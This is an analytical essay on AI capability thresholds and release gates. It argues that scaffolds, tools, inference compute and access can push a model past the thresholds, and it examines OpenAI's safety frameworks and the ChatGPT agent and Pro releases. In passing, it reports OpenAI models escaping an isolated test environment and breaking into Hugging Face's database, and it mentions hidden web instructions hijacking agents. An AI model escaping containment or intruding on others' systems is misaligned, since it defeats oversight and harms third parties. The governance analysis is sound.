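# Capability thresholds and the rest of the AI system: whether a gate on the model constrains what scaffolds, tools and access make possible

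## How a capability threshold works and what an AI system is made of

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer sets in advance, together with a promise about what it will do once one of its models reaches that level. Usually the developer promises to add stronger safeguards before release or else hold the model back. Some companies promise to stop development at the most dangerous levels. The abilities that worry them include helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Companies began publishing safety policies of this kind in September 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which contain capability thresholds.

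A release gate is a company's decision, based on a capability threshold, about whether and on what terms to release a model. The gate applies to the model itself, a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. But almost everyone uses the network as part of a larger system, and much of what that system can do depends on its other parts. So a gate on the network might not stop people from getting a dangerous capability some other way.

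### From threat model to release

A threshold policy starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm with a model, why, and by what steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the procedure for deliberate misuse. The developer describes the likely attackers and works out what the model would add to the means they already have. It uses this to set the threshold at the point where having the model would make it significantly easier for them to do severe harm, "relative to existing tools". This comparison matters because existing tools keep improving.

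The developer then evaluates the model. It cannot ethically test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model's help, so it uses proxy tasks: exam-style questions, trials in which people attempt a hard task with the model's help, or exercises in which the model itself tries some of the steps of an attack. Poor results are evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. But a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one, so testers work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They test a version that does not refuse, improve the prompts, add tools and allow more computation, aiming for roughly the effort a motivated attacker would make. Some further trick will always raise the score, so there is no natural place to stop, and Google DeepMind does not specify how much elicitation is enough.

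A developer can release a model that stays below the threshold with ordinary protections. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to do the harm, and must argue that the required safeguards will prevent users from getting the harm out of it. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, restricting access to vetted customers and guarding the weights against theft. The company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards suffice for release. Because developers cannot run a full evaluation every day, they also set a pass mark, called a safety buffer, some distance below the real threshold so that the model does not cross the threshold unnoticed between tests.

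### The parts of a system

GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The task of finding a flaw in a program shows what each part of such a system contributes. Suppose the program opens image files and crashes when the size recorded in a file is wrong.

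The model takes in text and puts out text. It was trained on a great deal of code, so if given the right function, it may point out that nothing there checks the file size. A weak model may not be able to do this. But on its own, the model cannot open the program's folders, run anything or keep notes from one session to the next.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it. A user can put it toward longer reasoning or more attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finds a given flaw in 2% of attempts (an invented figure) would find it at least once in a hundred attempts about 87% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent,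 because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone or something still has to pick out the good answers from the bad ones.

The scaffold, the software that runs the model on the task, does that sorting. It can give the model the program one file at a time, store the model's findings, send doubtful answers back for a second look and remove duplicates. Many people call it a harness, but the vocabulary is unsettled, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that gives the test and grades it. When testers evaluate an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps), Anthropic says they are evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

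Tools are what the model can operate through the scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Big Sleep, a flaw-finding system that pairs a model with a code browser, a sandbox (a sealed-off place for running programs) and a debugger (which shows what a program is doing while it runs). With these tools, the system can check a guess about a flaw by feeding the program a suspect image file and watching for a crash.

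Safeguards and access controls limit who gets this help. The model may refuse the request, or a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) may block it. Defenders also look for flaws, so a developer may want to allow a request from a security firm it has vetted but refuse the same request from an anonymous account.

The last part is the environment, which is the machines, networks and accounts that the system can reach. When a system finds a security flaw on an isolated test machine, the result is an entry in a report. If the machine has an internet connection and someone's passwords on it, the system could use the same skill to break into a stranger's server.

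The parts around a model can change what the whole system is able to do. Riegler and colleagues built a flaw-finding pipeline around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in a program with planted weaknesses. They then removed the parts that people had written by hand for the task, including pattern matching for suspicious code and a stock of prepared inputs. Without them, the same model found none of the flaws when a crash had to confirm the finding, and two when citing the right line was enough. This was a single target, and most of the skill came from the people who wrote the pipeline. The result still matters for a gate on the model, because the full system found all nine flaws regardless of where the skill came from.

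### The problem stated exactly

Let C(m, s, b, t) be the capability of model m when scaffold s runs it with inference budget b and tools t. Treating capability as a single number is a harmless simplification here. A developer measures C at one setting, C(m, s₀, b₀, t₀), and compares the result with a threshold T. If the result is no higher than T, the developer releases the model without the stronger safeguards.

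Now let R be the set of all settings (s, b, t) that users can actually reach after release. Safeguards, access rules and the environment do not appear inside C, and they do their work by making R smaller. The gate protects only if

C(m, s, b, t) ≤ T for every (s, b, t) in R.

The test checks this inequality at one point. Everything else rests on the assumption that no other point in R lies much higher.

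Developers know that a threshold on a model involves the other variables. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The definition therefore includes t, even though the label is applied to m.

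In this invented example, a developer has a hundred programs with one hidden flaw in each, scores a system by how many flaws it finds, and sets T at 50.

| Setting (invented) | Scaffold | Attempts | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | simple | 1 | file reader | 18 |
| More attempts | simple | 20 | file reader | 27 |
| Debugger added | simple | 1 | file reader, debugger | 26 |
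| Better scaffold | elaborate | 1 | file reader | 24 |
| All three changes | elaborate | 20 | file reader, debugger | 64 |

The model passes with a score of 18, but users can reach 64. Each change looks modest on its own, so a careful tester who tried them separately and added up the gains would predict a score of 41 and still pass the model. That prediction is too low because the changes reinforce one another. Twenty attempts help little when nothing shows which one worked. The debugger shows which one did, and the better scaffold acts on that information.

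A safety buffer of 20 points would lower the pass mark to 30, and this model would still pass. To guarantee that a model that passes stays under T, the buffer must be at least as large as the gap between the tested setting and the best reachable one, which here is 46 points. But a developer would know the size of that gap only if it had already tested the better setting, so in practice the buffer is a guess about settings that nobody has tried.

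### Four routes round a gate

The table is an example of a *weak test*, in which users already had a better scaffold, a bigger budget or more tools on the day of release than the testers had used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a real gap like this. In 2024 Glazunov and Brand raised scores on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tasks for language models, by up to twenty times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. Their result shows how far a test score can fall below what the same model can do with better techniques, though a twentyfold gain can start from a very low score and so is not evidence that any model crossed a threshold. The developer can fix a weak test by testing harder.

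More thorough testing before release does not solve the problem of a *later change*. Suppose the developer tested the model with the best scaffold then available, measured a score of 44 and released it. Eight months later, a hobbyist publishes a better scaffold that raises the score to 64 without changing the model's weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains. For most techniques, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty. Where a technique itself needed extra training, this typically took under 1% of the computation used in the original training. They drew their figures from other people's papers and had no great confidence in any single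 one, and the models are long out of date, but a gate still has to account for large improvements that need little extra computation. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The natural answer is to test again at intervals, as several policies provide, but this is only useful if the developer can still do something about a model that fails.

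An *ungated model* is a different problem, because it can arise even when the gate works perfectly. The developer holds back m, but someone else takes another model m′, which is weaker on a like-for-like test and perhaps free to download, and builds a pipeline for which C(m′, s′, b′, t′) exceeds T. The small model's results in the experiment by Riegler and colleagues suggest that this is possible for planted flaws. The argument over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in 2026, is mainly about whether the same holds for hard, real ones. This route also raises a problem for the threshold itself. If T marks what a model adds "relative to existing tools", and those tools now include m′ with a good pipeline, then m adds less than it did, and its developer could fairly argue that the threshold should move up, even though the danger in the world would be no smaller.

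The remaining route is *use before release*. A release gate controls when the public gets access to a model, but the developer's own staff, testers and automated agents can use it earlier, often in versions that don't refuse requests. In July 2026 Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. A decision about release could not have prevented this, because the incident did not involve a release. A policy can also cover the stages before release. Eight of the twelve policies that METR compared set conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and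 defences against misuse once customers have access.

### Why developers gate the model

One good reason to put the gate on the model is cost. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while a scaffold is ordinary software that a competent programmer can write. Few organisations can afford to develop such a system, but a great many can build a scaffold, a contrast that Davidson and colleagues had already drawn in 2023. It is much easier to imagine enforcing a rule on a handful of companies than on everyone who writes a script around a model.

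The other reason is that the developer controls the model as long as the weights stay on its own servers. It can delay the model, watch how people use it, or withdraw it. It has no such power over a customer's scaffold, which it may never see. The weights also stay the same until the developer changes them, so testers have a fixed object to test. Finally, the model affects every setting at once, because a scaffold that works very well with m is useless to someone who cannot get m, unless m′ is good enough to replace it.

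Governments reasoned in a similar way. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) explains that rules came to focus on the trained model when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations that determined what AI could do. Ansari thinks this account is becoming incomplete. Users can now buy extra capability as inference compute, scaffolds turn a modest model into a strong agent, and small models on consumer hardware do work that used to need a data centre. A developer can still meter inference compute when the model runs on its own servers, but it has much less control over a scaffold on a customer's machine and none over someone else's small model on a laptop.

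## What the developers' safety policies say they test

OpenAI says what it promises to test in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, contains the company's own thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. When it published the later document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

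The Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

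### Thresholds for a model and for a model with tools

Some thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe what it can do with tools. The middle column quotes OpenAI's wording for what has the capability.

| Threshold | What has the ability | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | "The model" | Help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat |
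| Biology and chemistry, Critical | "The model", or a model "connected to tools and equipment" | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process without human help |
| Cybersecurity, High | "The model" | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | "A tool-augmented model", or "model" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
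| AI self-improvement, High | "The model's impact" | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | "The model" | Fully automate AI research |

The High threshold for cybersecurity involves tools, even though OpenAI names them only at the Critical level. A model can't automate a whole attack unless someone connects it to a terminal and a network.

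OpenAI also uses "model" and "system" loosely elsewhere. It defines the biological and cyber areas by the abilities of "an AI model" and self-improvement by the abilities of "an AI system". It describes thresholds in general as things that "an AI system" might do or help someone do. OpenAI probably didn't mean to distinguish between the two terms.

Still, because the Critical wording names the tools, it rules out one argument. If a model can exploit flaws only when it has a debugger, the company couldn't argue that the debugger supplies the capability and that the model itself remains below the threshold. The company could at least try this under the High wording, though its own rules for testing would make the argument weak.

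The phrase "tool-augmented" could cover a model with a web browser or one with a private collection of attack software. In the earlier notation, OpenAI has to judge whether C(m, s, b, t) exceeds T for some t, without a list of the tools that t may include. A success with realistic tools would show that the model has crossed the threshold, but a failure would show only that those tools weren't enough. None of the thresholds specifies a scaffold or an amount of inference compute either.

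OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice in biology against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as other AI tools improve. Even if a free model released in 2026 can already help a novice, OpenAI still has to count all the help its next model adds to the tools of 2021.

The High threshold for cybersecurity has no such date. It concerns "existing bottlenecks", so if a cheap pipeline had already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that a new model does not remove it. OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which areas to track count against that argument, because they compare AI with what people could do without frontier AI, again giving 2021 as an example.

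### How hard the testers have to try

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability the attacker in its threat model could get from a model it plans to release. It wants testers to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. It also wants them to account for the access users will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, it wants testers to try fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

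These instructions directly address the weak test. A tester who followed them in the invented example with a hundred flawed programs would have had to use the elaborate scaffold.

But OpenAI doesn't specify how many times its staff should run a task or how long they should spend improving a scaffold before they accept a low score. The highest settings presumably include the longest reasoning that OpenAI sells, but a tester could still run a task once or ten thousand times. The difference in results could be large when a crash can confirm which attempt worked. "Best presently-available" also can't include a scaffold that a criminal group has built and kept to itself.

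The High threshold for biology concerns novices. A novice probably can't write a good scaffold but can download one that an expert wrote, so the test should use the best scaffold that experts have shared. This is the most natural reading of "presently-available".

Most of the testing is automatic. OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations, which measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can add slower and more expensive work, such as testing by outside experts or laboratory studies. Its example of a biological evaluation tests both the information a system gives and how well the system works with relevant tools, so these tests can cover more than the model alone.

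A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes an overall judgement based on the scores and how reliable the tests were. It can ask for more research, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Relying on judgement lets the group discount a reassuring score from a badly run test, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to prove that OpenAI has broken its policy.

An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI generally doesn't commit to any level of assurance about the safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to elicitation, because OpenAI has promised to use good scaffolds without specifying how confident it must be that better ones wouldn't change the result.

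### What follows from treating a test as a lower bound

In both documents, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Taken literally, this means that a result above the threshold shows the model has crossed it, but a result below the threshold can't show that the model is safe.

Yet OpenAI seems to make the opposite claim in the Frontier Governance Framework. It says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. Both claims can be true. A test score may overstate what the model can do, because proxy tasks are often easier than the real tasks, or understate it, because users may find a better scaffold than the testers had.

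Suppose we could put everything on one scale. Let L be the measured score, p the amount by which an easy proxy flatters the model, and e the amount that better elicitation would add. The real capability is then

L − p + e,

and it stays at or below the threshold T only if e ≤ T − L + p. With an invented score of 30, a proxy that flatters the model by 15 and a threshold of 50, the model is safe as long as better elicitation adds no more than 35 points.

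After release, e tends to grow as people publish better scaffolds, while p stays the same unless someone changes the test. A low score that was good evidence in January may therefore be poor evidence by December. Given the lower-bound statement, OpenAI should leave a margin when it tests a model and reassess the model later.

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to allow for uncertainty in its assessments, watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It adds in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will use "appropriate safety margins", but does not say how large they will be or how it will calculate them.

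OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule out a crossing, even though it had no direct evidence of one. This precaution puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Astra, which the company later rated Critical. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and with expert assessments available, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

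The precaution works best when a model's scores are already alarming, and gives less guidance when a model scores moderately well with today's scaffolds. If every test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, OpenAI can't strictly rule out much. In practice it must decide when the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore, and neither document specifies how small that is.

### What sets off a new test

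The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the associated risks in an earlier safeguards report. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
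- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, the option to fine-tune it or the release of its weights, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly.

This list covers much more than new models. OpenAI could build an agent from an old model without changing its weights and still have to assess it. The words "substantial" and "significant" leave a lot of room for judgement, though, and when it's unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

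A footnote narrows the list a little. If a model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions it has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain. This seems sensible for compression but less so for fine-tuning, given the large gains Davidson and colleagues found from cheap extra training.

All four examples concern OpenAI's own actions. In the earlier example, a hobbyist's scaffold raises a released model's score from 44 to 64, past the threshold of 50. OpenAI hasn't deployed or updated anything, so nothing on the list obliges it to act. It has only promised, more generally, to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations. That could mean testing the released model again or writing better tests for the next one, which would do nothing about the model already in use.

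The Frontier Governance Framework has a stronger rule for models that fall under the EU AI Act. For each of these models, OpenAI writes a report on the risks and why it considers them acceptable. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that conclusion, it will reassess the risks and update the report. Its examples are further training after the main training run, new uses of the model or new connections to OpenAI's own systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The examples don't include a scaffold built outside OpenAI, but the general rule would cover one if OpenAI learned how well it worked.

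OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

Whether the hobbyist's scaffold has changed "the model's capabilities" depends on what that phrase means. If it means what the weights can do with the scaffold OpenAI originally used, they haven't changed, and the old report can stand. If it means the most that anyone can now get out of the model, they have risen by 20 points. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's view that a test is a lower bound on what "may emerge in real world use". But OpenAI would have to run the test again to measure that rise, and it has promised a decision every six months rather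 than a test, saying only that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations.

The exception for an upcoming release is also generous. Companies often keep an old model available after its successor comes out, and a new scaffold may work well with both, so the old model's assessment may still be inaccurate after the release.

OpenAI could close much of this gap through its existing commitment to record its justification when it accepts a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. One of the listed conditions could be a public scaffold that raises the model's score on a named test by a stated amount. OpenAI would then know before releasing the model what should prompt it to reassess the risks.

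Two other developers once tied new tests to the passage of time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. It also asked its testers for an informal forecast of how far results might rise with better elicitation before the next round, which amounts to a guess at e. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, the company committed to giving models scaffolding during tests so that the results would also reflect the systems people were likely to build.

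Both companies have since replaced their 2024 policies, but a fixed testing schedule is still a useful comparison. Under a six-month schedule, a new test comes due even if nobody has noticed the hobbyist's scaffold or proved that it matters. But a good scaffold that appears the week after a test can go unexamined for almost half a year. Combining a fixed schedule with a rule about known improvements would work better than using either alone.

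### When another developer has no gate

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The clause concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more dangerous model adds when others already exist.

It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

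The argument for the clause is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival, blocking it at OpenAI burdens legitimate users and protects almost nobody. The argument against it is that two unsafeguarded models may be worse than one, because they may be good at different steps of an attack and an attacker who loses access to one can move to the other. OpenAI addresses this by requiring that overall risk not meaningfully increase, but it makes that judgement itself and has a commercial reason to find the extra risk small. It must also stay more protective than its rival, which limits the damage from a single bad judgement but wouldn't prevent a slow decline in which each company stays slightly more protective than the worst.

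The clause also fits the ungated model poorly. It concerns a "frontier AI model developer" whose system has reached a threshold. Suppose that a small open-weight model falls far below High in its developer's tests, and that a security researcher then builds a pipeline that enables it to reach High. On a literal reading, the clause doesn't apply, because the model's developer hasn't released a High system and the researcher isn't a frontier developer. This prevents OpenAI from using every such pipeline as a reason to relax, but it also leaves the policy with no settled way to take account of them.

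One item in OpenAI's guidelines does help with this route, which is that at the High level for cybersecurity, the company is to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. If defenders fix a flaw, it no longer matters which model or scaffold an attacker would have used to find it. However, OpenAI doesn't specify how much it will contribute, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it had done enough.

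### Use inside the company

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some use before release. A High rating in any of the three areas requires security controls, partly to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards can restrict the model's environment, for example by limiting its internet access, passwords and permissions. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards throughout development.

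*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this attention to internal use as a large improvement on the previous version, but calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also expresses moderate concern about where the thresholds lie, especially in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only area in which a High rating triggers this protection for internal use, so if OpenAI sets that threshold too high or tests for it badly, the protection never starts.

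OpenAI's rules on elicitation require testers to switch off refusals, choose the strongest settings and attach the best scaffold, so a better test means running a more dangerous system. Yet a test isn't obviously a "large-scale internal deployment", and nobody knows whether the model is High until the test is over. OpenAI can choose to assess an unfinished version of a model if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. That would help, but it too depends on a good forecast.

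The Frontier Governance Framework adds little here. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model might evade the company's oversight.

### OpenAI's clauses and the four routes

| Route | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
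| Weak test | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | Safety margins; a model may count as over the threshold if OpenAI can't rule it out | Number of attempts, choice of tools, size of the margin |
| Later change | New assessment for significant agents, features and changes in access; OpenAI watches for new techniques | Update if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds; a decision every six months | Whether a stranger's scaffold counts as a change in the model's capabilities |
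| Ungated model | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under conditions; support for cyberdefence | No separate rule | A weak model that crosses the line only with a good pipeline |
| Use before release | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity, and throughout development at Critical | Internal use in some cases | Tests on models that OpenAI hasn't yet rated |

OpenAI doesn't rely mainly on testing the model to address harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election. It believes this risk may be best addressed through "system level mitigations" like monitoring after release. One persuasive message may be harmless, and the damage may come from sending a million of them through fake accounts, which a test of the model wouldn't reveal. A cyberattack that takes thousands of attempts also depends on scale, but OpenAI still puts the model's capabilities at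 the centre of its cybersecurity tiers.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. In a post the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra showed the growing risk.

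OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early November. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

In 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models, and it expected, but did not firmly promise, to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model". It also undertook to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described safeguards for Astra in the September post, but it seems to have rated its first Critical model under the old text, which did not specify safeguards for the Critical standard.

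OpenAI has changed its practice through separate announcements, and some of the new rules depend on tools as well as the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company now requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. The requirement covers the testing that the Preparedness Framework left unclear, and it applies even to models without a Critical rating.

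In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside customers. Each time, the company considers whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". This comes closer to judging the whole system than most of the 2025 thresholds do. But OpenAI states no trigger for reviewing the hobbyist's scaffold, since a model that has already reached outside customers has no further stage to pass.

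## Products made by adding tools or thinking time to an existing model

A developer can make a more capable product from an existing model by connecting it to a browser and a terminal or by letting it think longer about each question. OpenAI's policy covers such products when the change is significant, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant. The best evidence of how OpenAI and Google decide is in their system cards (Google calls them model cards), which are reports on a release's tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with it.

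### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined two earlier products: deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports, and Operator, which used websites through a browser. ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and read files from services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the company had also tested deep research for dangerous capabilities, with extra tests for the risks of browsing, though Fortune (2025) reported that its system card came out weeks after that product's launch.

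The agent combines added tools with a changed model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a new model in the same family as o3, a reasoning model that works through problems at length before answering. Some of the agent's new ability may have come from training rather than from the tools, and the published tests can't fully separate the two.

OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry. It was the first model the company had rated High for biological risk, according to a statement by OpenAI's Boaz Barak in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to High, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor gains could together raise a model to that level.

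The main biology tests used a version of the agent that doesn't refuse requests, with browsing switched on. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. It scored higher than any other model at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but still below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3 with browsing on the protocol test. After OpenAI removed more of the cases where a model could find the answer online, o3 also scored below the expert median.

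SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, found clearer signs that the tools mattered. Eight of its staff judged the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that gain little from gathering sources, and better on tasks that gain a lot. SecureBio also gave the agent ten very hard questions that relied on a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which slightly favours any other model.

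The product changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had been searching and running code at length, but it began answering after about fifteen seconds, and it scored below o3 on two further sets of questions. The results of testing a product, unlike those of testing only the weights, depend on how the developer is running it at the time.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to use the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could turn days of research into minutes for people with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced user by months. The agent did worse on tasks that required it to act through tools, perhaps because of technical glitches.

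In cybersecurity, OpenAI found the agent comparable to o3 and below the High threshold. The agent had a terminal, standard attack tools and twelve attempts at each puzzle, but OpenAI based this comparison on results without browsing, so that no model could look up a published solution. This was reasonable, since nobody has published a solution for breaking into a particular company's network. But an attacker using the product could use its browser to read documentation and look up known flaws. Testing the agent on unpublished puzzles with browsing switched on would have measured this advantage. OpenAI already had a set of unpublished biology questions, on which browsing helped somewhat.

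Because of the High rating, OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse. It trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed help with research that could be used for good or harm. It also filters all of the agent's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the user may see it. Because the agent acts through tools, the filters check its tool calls as well as the user's messages and the final answers. On difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content. Human reviewers can ban users who get past the filters.

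OpenAI also restricted the agent's tools. At launch, the terminal could download only images and certain datasets, and the agent had no memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI set these limits mainly to stop hidden instructions on a web page from hijacking the agent, but they also reduce what a malicious user can do with it.

NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for giving the High rating without waiting for definitive evidence. A review called *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place. The system card mentions additional controls against theft of the version that doesn't refuse requests, but not whether they meet the High standard.

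### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models for hard problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting for parallel inference compute. The usual guess is that Pro versions produce several lines of reasoning at once and then select the best answer. The weights don't change, so these releases show more clearly than ChatGPT agent whether OpenAI thinks a gain from inference compute needs its own assessment.

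OpenAI hasn't always treated these products the same way. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. OpenAI's *o3-pro* page advertises "consistently better answers" at ten times o3's price per token. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the decision, saying that these reports are called *system* cards because the model isn't all that matters. He accepted that OpenAI might have had good reasons to skip a full assessment, but thought it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI releases in detail, had already made a similar complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that OpenAI's results for an earlier model reflected neither the version it released nor the Pro version.

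OpenAI's later account of ChatGPT agent strengthens the case for testing o3-pro. If OpenAI's models before the agent were already close to the High threshold in biology, even a modest gain from thinking longer might have pushed one of them over it. OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-5, two months after o3-pro. It called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and didn't repeat most of the tests, but it repeated the biological ones because the model was near the High threshold and parallel compute could raise the scores.

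OpenAI published less about the next few releases. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe accidentally spending $6,000 running GPT-5.2 Pro on biology research tasks. They had meant to use the cheaper ordinary version, but Pro did much better. They then looked for OpenAI's safety results for Pro and found none. They also found none for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

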